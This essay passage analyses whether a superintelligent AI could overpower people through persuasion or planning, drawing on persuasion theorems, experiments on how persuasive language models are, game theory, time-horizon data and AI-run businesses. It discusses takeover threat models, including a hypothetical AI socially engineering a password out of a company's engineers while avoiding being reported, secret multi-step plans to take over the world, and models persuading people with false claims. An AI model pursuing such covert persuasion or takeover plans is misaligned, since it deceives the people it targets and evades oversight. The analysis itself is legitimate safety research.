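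No other investigation does better, because a rational listener's beliefs must average out to her prior. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she would already be more confident. Suppose that her prior is p, that she acts once her belief reaches a higher threshold t, and that this happens with probability q. Her belief is at least t in those cases and at least zero in the others, so it averages at least qt. That average must equal p, and therefore

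q ≤ p/t

For the judge, the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Similar reasoning gives a limit on deception. If the claim is false, the chance that a listener acts on it is at most p(1 − t)/(t(1 − p)), which is 43% for the judge. A listener who gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, and acts only when she is 90% sure, will act on a false one at most about once in 900 times.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the persuader gains no more in any other communication game, even if he can lie or hide results, because a rational listener allows for that. But this limit applies to his average gain across true and false claims. When the facts favour the persuader, he can reveal them, so a prosecutor can convict a guilty defendant every time.

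### How real listeners differ

The theorem assumes that the listener knows how the persuader selects evidence, updates her beliefs correctly and starts from a fixed prior that the persuader shares. It also assumes that the persuader doesn't use bribes or threats. The first assumption is often false of real people. If a chatbot knows of ten studies and mentions only the four that support its case, a listener who doesn't think about the other six will be too easily convinced.

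People also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the prosecutor runs one investigation and has several experts report its result, and the judge mistakes their reports for independent findings. Each report can then be much weaker. With ten reports, the investigation can point to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 92% of the innocent ones. One such report should raise her belief only from 30% to 32%, but ten independent ones would raise it to 50%. The limit on convictions rises quickly:

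| Reports of the same investigation | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 99% |

This mistake is called correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people made it, though some were much more prone to it than others.

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin) proves that a persuader with enough sources can make a listener who treats them as independent believe almost anything, even the opposite of the truth. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the listener consults three sources that are each right two-thirds of the time. When the answer is yes, the persuader has all three say yes half the time, and has two of them, chosen at random, say no the other half. He does the reverse when the answer is no. Each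 source is still right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is wrong half the time. With ten sources that are each right 60% of the time, he can mislead her two-thirds of the time, and with more sources, each with accuracy closer to 50%, the figure approaches 100%. The paper calls this a worst case, because the listener never suspects any connection between the sources.

Other mistakes change the limit without removing it. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) considers a judge who moves only halfway from her old belief to the correct new one. If her prior is 25% and her threshold for convicting is 50%, a prosecutor can win at most a third of cases with a single report, compared with half if the judge is rational. More reports wouldn't help him with a rational judge, but they help here because the slow judge never completely rules out guilt, so he can keep trying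 after a report that clears the defendant. Even then, he can't win more than 62.5% of cases.

### Finding the best message

The best policy for persuading a judge with two choices is easy to work out. But a financial adviser who recommends one of 30 stocks, each with three possible prospects, faces about 2 × 10^14 combinations of prospects. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) proved that when the stocks are independent but have different odds, calculating how well the best policy would do is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any 3-SAT formula.

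As with other hardness results, there are ways round this. The problem is easy if all the stocks have the same odds. In general, an adviser who can sample typical cases can get close to the best result, provided that investors will follow advice that is very slightly against their interests. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) reports that restricting the number of possible messages makes it NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, but that some natural cases are easy. In any case, a persuader only needs a policy that works better than its rivals' policies.

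### How persuasive AI already is

In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent agreed more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant. This suggested that AI persuades people by tailoring its arguments to them.

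A much larger study found little benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points to the shift. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

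Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the strongest comparison of AI with skilled people, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Everyone communicated by text, and nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

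| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Among listeners who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

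*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, with 12,988 people, conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a video advert raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours AI, because the advert lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation had seven turns.

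AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach produced the fewest. In the contest with canvassers, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Because these actions required only small sacrifices, the results are weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into giving up their savings or betraying an employer.

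### Whether the facts have to be true

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive, since telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

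In the 2026 contest with experts, listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, and true and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A rational listener who couldn't check the claims would have discounted all of them. These listeners apparently didn't discount them enough, so the theorem's limit gives them little protection.

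### Signs of levelling off

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, and at that rate a millionfold increase would add less than 10. Training methods mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. This is evidence of diminishing returns to size, but not of a maximum that no AI could exceed.

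The contest with experts better indicates what might limit AI's persuasiveness. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When restricted to human speed and length, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. It had been winning by making more points, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with 12 under the restriction. There was no sign that its individual arguments were better.

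That advantage can't grow much further in a short conversation. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the unrestricted AI typically wrote about 1,900 words, which take around eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. A superintelligence could write a million words in 14 minutes, but a person couldn't read them. To be much more persuasive, it would need better arguments or more of the person's time. The experiments can't show how much better arguments could get, because every model in them was weaker than the best ones available in December 2026.

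Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the shift remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Many people now talk to AI every day, but nobody yet knows whether regular conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

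### The dog, the bone and the average voter

The experiments count against Barak and Edelman's comparison of persuading people to getting a bone from a dog, because AI changed the minds of many people who had disagreed with it. People, unlike dogs, can follow an argument. But the dog also wants the bone, and nobody has tested whether AI can talk people out of something they value that much. The result at equal speed also fits Barak and Edelman's view, because AI beat the debaters by writing fast, and so far there is no evidence that greater intelligence would have added much.

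Heninger and Johnson's point about unpredictable people matters less when the aim is to move an average. If 100,000 voters each have a 2% chance of changing sides, and they decide independently, about 2,000 will switch, give or take 90. The campaign can't name any of them in advance, but it can predict the total very well. (The total is harder to predict if a scandal or a rival campaign moves many voters at once.)

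An AI can also choose whom to approach. Suppose it needs a password from any one of a company's 500 engineers, and each has a 1% chance of handing it over. Asking them all gives it a 99% chance of success. It could improve its odds by starting with sympathisers, since the petition experiments found that conversations changed behaviour mostly among people who already supported the cause. But asking many people is risky. If one in 50 of those who refuse reports the request, the company will receive about ten reports. Heninger and Johnson's point is strongest when the AI must persuade a particular person, such as the official who must approve a decision, or when it needs to keep control of someone for years.

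An AI assistant could also help listeners by checking claims, looking for missing evidence and noticing when ten articles came from the same source. That help would bring them closer to the rational listener whom the theorem protects. Listeners in these experiments had no such assistant and heard no rival AI argue the other side.

Researchers could test the theorem's limit by giving people a set of claims, telling them that 30% are true and that an AI will argue for every one, and paying them to accept only claims that are at least 50% likely to be true. Rational listeners would accept at most 60% of the claims on average. If people accepted more than that, and the share kept rising with stronger models, the limit would not hold for them. Repeating the test with a fixed number of words would show whether smarter models make better arguments or just more of them. Adding an assistant or a rival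 AI would show whether either brings acceptance back to 60% or less.

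## Does superior planning give strategic dominance?

An AI that can't persuade people might still outplan them in business, politics or war. Hardness theorems apply to both sides of such a contest, so the outcome depends on whose imperfect strategy is better.

### Chess without perfect play

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time. Their version leaves out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a game can last exponentially long. With a suitable version of that rule, a program could search every line of play using only polynomial memory, and nobody has proved that perfect play would still need exponential time.

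The theorem describes how the difficulty of chess grows with the size of the board, but real chess is always played on an 8×8 board. In principle, a table could list the best move for each of the roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, but nobody can build it. Complete tables exist only for positions with up to seven pieces. Still, Barak and Edelman acknowledge that even the best human players can't compete meaningfully with software on an ordinary laptop.

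The number of possible moves is a poor guide to how hard a game is. Fraenkel uses nim as a counterexample, because moderate-sized games of nim have more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), a child who moves first can beat any superintelligence by taking two counters from the first heap and following the same rule on every later turn.

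Chess also offers some evidence about people who work with AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would now add nothing. Still, a person who copies an engine's moves is as hard to beat as that engine. Chess therefore supports giving people tools as good as their opponent's, but it gives no reason to think their own judgement would help.

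### Equilibria that are hard to find

In many contests players move at the same time or hide information, so each player's best choice depends on what the others will probably do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random.

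In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved the same for two. Problems in PPAD always have an answer, which is why NP-hardness is the wrong measure for them. The standard example can be described as a building with 2^n rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out. We start in a room that has only a door out and must find another room with only one door. Following the path always leads to such a room, because the path could only loop back if some room had a second door in. But the walk could take about 2^n steps, and nobody knows a method that is always much faster. A problem is in PPAD if it reduces to this one, and PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD also reduces to it.

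If P = NP, a fast method exists for all of them, but a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out such a method. The result also concerns games in general. If two players have directly opposed interests and their payoff table is small enough to write down, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly.

Programs learned to play such games well without solving the general problem. In 2017 Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit poker, and in 2019 Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games. In 2022 Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. Since then, general-purpose language models have played full games of Diplomacy against one another. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented a program that played one of the most successful players of Stratego, a war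 game with hidden pieces, and won 15 games, lost one and drew four. With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium strategy guarantees little, because the others can team up against the player using it.

### What a fair coin guarantees

One theorem does protect the weaker side. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for two-player games in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. If x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose each of their options, and E(x, y) is the first player's average payoff, then

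max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y) = v

The number v is the value of the game. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second has one that loses at most v on average against any opponent.

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Bob flips his coin fairly. If Alice shows heads with probability p, her chance of winning is

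p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

whatever p is. Alice could be a superintelligence that has read everything Bob ever wrote, and she would still win half the time. But if Bob picks for himself and shows heads 60% of the time, she can win 60% by always showing heads. People are bad at choosing randomly. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built simple machines at Bell Labs that beat most human players by spotting patterns in their choices.

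The same protection can work in a much larger game. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for two-player poker with fixed bet sizes that loses on average at most about a thousandth of the larger opening bet per hand, even against a perfect opponent. Someone could play against it for a lifetime without being sure of having an edge. A superintelligence that stuck to the rules could not beat it by a larger average margin than a perfect opponent could.

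Outside games, the guarantee is much less useful. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and an intruder tries one of them. If the guard chooses by coin flip, the intruder gets in half the time. With ten doors, the guard's best strategy lets the intruder in 90% of the time. The theorem holds in both cases, but the value of the second game heavily favours the intruder, and the only way to change it is to add guards or block doors. Even ten guards on ten doors fail if the intruder finds an entrance missing from the plan, such as a drain, and a superintelligence would probably be good at finding such entrances.

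The theorem also applies only when the players' interests are directly opposed, but both sides can lose a war or a price war. Its guarantee is useful only to a player who can work out the right probabilities, which is impractical in most large contests.

### Long tasks and long-range plans

Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to fade as the horizon lengthens. The best-known measurements of AI over long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

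The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

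Everyday work may be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, including figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80% success rate, a METR-style estimate puts the best models' time horizon at 26.7 hours, while the internal data imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Any AI would fail those, however capable it was, so including them would make the measured horizon too short.

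A time horizon measures how much work a task takes, not how far ahead someone must forecast to do it, so even a perfect measurement would not settle the argument with Barak and Edelman. A programmer can spend 27 hours on a program without forecasting anything, since the computer will behave the same way next week, while a central banker can decide on an interest rate in a minute but has to think a year or more ahead. Barak and Edelman class software as a short-term goal, so METR's trend is roughly what they would expect.

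METR's newer tests come a little closer to strategy. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train AI for work like this, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That difficulty could explain the gap even if there is no limit on how good judgement can get.

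### AI in charge of a business

Running a business is a better test because the decisions interact over time. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. On a leaderboard from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged a final balance of $15,515 over five runs, 39% more than Claude Opus 5 in second place. Better models kept an advantage over the simulated year, but the task consisted of many small decisions with quick feedback, under rules the designers had written.

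AIs have done worse at running real businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI in such roles, put an AI called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, permits and job adverts competently, but in about a month it spent over $16,000 and took only $5,700 in sales. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed its limited memory, since it forgot old orders. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another AI-run shop that was losing money fast.

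In a larger test, three newer models each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules, which banned cold outreach and anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Largest loss |
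|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Astra came first by spending little, including only $65 per business on advertising. All three AIs lost money, so doing nothing would have produced a better result. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, and none took part for comparison. The experiment shows that current models don't easily make quick profits, but it was far too short to test a strategy.

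None of these failures is good evidence of a limit on long-range planning. Any stock list would have prevented Mona's mistake with the gloves, which had nothing to do with unpredictable markets. An earlier AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot. That failure is more relevant to conflict, because the reporters had no better business plan than the AI but used a tactic it wasn't ready for.

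### What wargames can measure

Most wargame studies have not measured strategic skill, although wargames seem to be the most direct test of it. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's intentions, and in nearly every game at least one of them used a tactical nuclear weapon. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made mostly similar choices but differed on some individual actions.

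These studies are useful evidence of how readily AI escalates. They can't show whether it would defeat human commanders, because Payne's models played only each other and Lamparth's experiment compared choices instead of counting victories. Even a wargame with a winner depends on its designers' assumptions about how armies and voters react, so an AI that wins repeatedly may have learned more about those assumptions than about war.

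### A 51% chance of winning each round

Gwern argues that the effects of intelligence accumulate while luck evens out. Suppose an AI has a 51% chance of winning each round of a contest, the rounds are independent, and whoever wins more rounds wins overall:

| Rounds | AI's chance of winning overall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 98% |

An advantage too small to notice in one round becomes almost decisive after 10,001 rounds. Playing even 1,001 rounds takes about four years if each round is a day's trading, and about 5,000 years if each is a five-year plan.

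Resources matter too. Suppose the loser of each round gives the winner one unit, and the game continues until one side has nothing left. If both sides start with 100 units, the AI wins 98% of the time. If the AI starts with 10 units and its opponent with 100, the AI wins only about a third of the time. That is much better than the 9% it would have with no edge, but the richer, slightly less skilful opponent is still more likely to win.

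Some plans fail if a single step fails. Barak and Edelman suggest that taking over the world might require an AI to set up many companies, win political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anyone noticing. If a secret plan has ten steps and one failure exposes it, a 51% chance of success at each step gives about a 0.1% chance of success overall. The AI would need about a 95% chance at each step to succeed 60% of the time.

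A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI has to find only one long-range plan that works, so they would have to show that every such plan fails. This is a fair criticism of the essay's confident title. But the AI would also have to recognise the good plan in advance among many that look equally promising, and Barak and Edelman think intelligence helps least with that kind of forecast.

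A more serious problem for Barak and Edelman's view is that an AI might not need a long-range plan. If a firm grows 1% faster than an equal rival every month, it is 3.3 times as large after ten years, even if nobody plans more than a month ahead. It can then spend its profits on chips, staff and lawyers. Gwern makes the related point that when the effects of several stages of work multiply, someone who is 10% better at each of six stages produces 77% more. Barak and Edelman would have to answer that rivals will have equally good short-term AI, which would remove the monthly advantage. That depends on who owns the best models and how quickly others can copy them, which no theorem settles.

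### Evidence that would decide between them

Investors could run Barak and Edelman's imagined contest by funding pairs of small firms with equal money and the same AI engineers. A person would lead one firm in each pair and an AI would lead the other. The leaders in some pairs could change course every week, while those in the rest would have to commit to a plan for two years. After five or ten years, the investors would compare what the firms were worth. Reputation would be a poor measure. Barak and Edelman cite Jack Welch, who ran General Electric, as a leader whose success is hard to judge even in hindsight.

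If the AI-led firms did much better with weekly decisions but no better with two-year plans, Barak and Edelman would be right that AI's advantage is limited to short horizons. If the AI-led firms kept their lead under both rules, Barak and Edelman's claim would look wrong. Adding pairs in which the human-led firm had slightly weaker AI engineers would test Gwern's argument. If it is correct, the human-led firm should fall further behind as the other firm reinvests its profits.

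The experiment could detect only a large effect. If AI-led firms won 60% of the pairs, about 270 pairs would be enough to distinguish this reliably from an even contest, but if they won 51%, it would take about 27,000.
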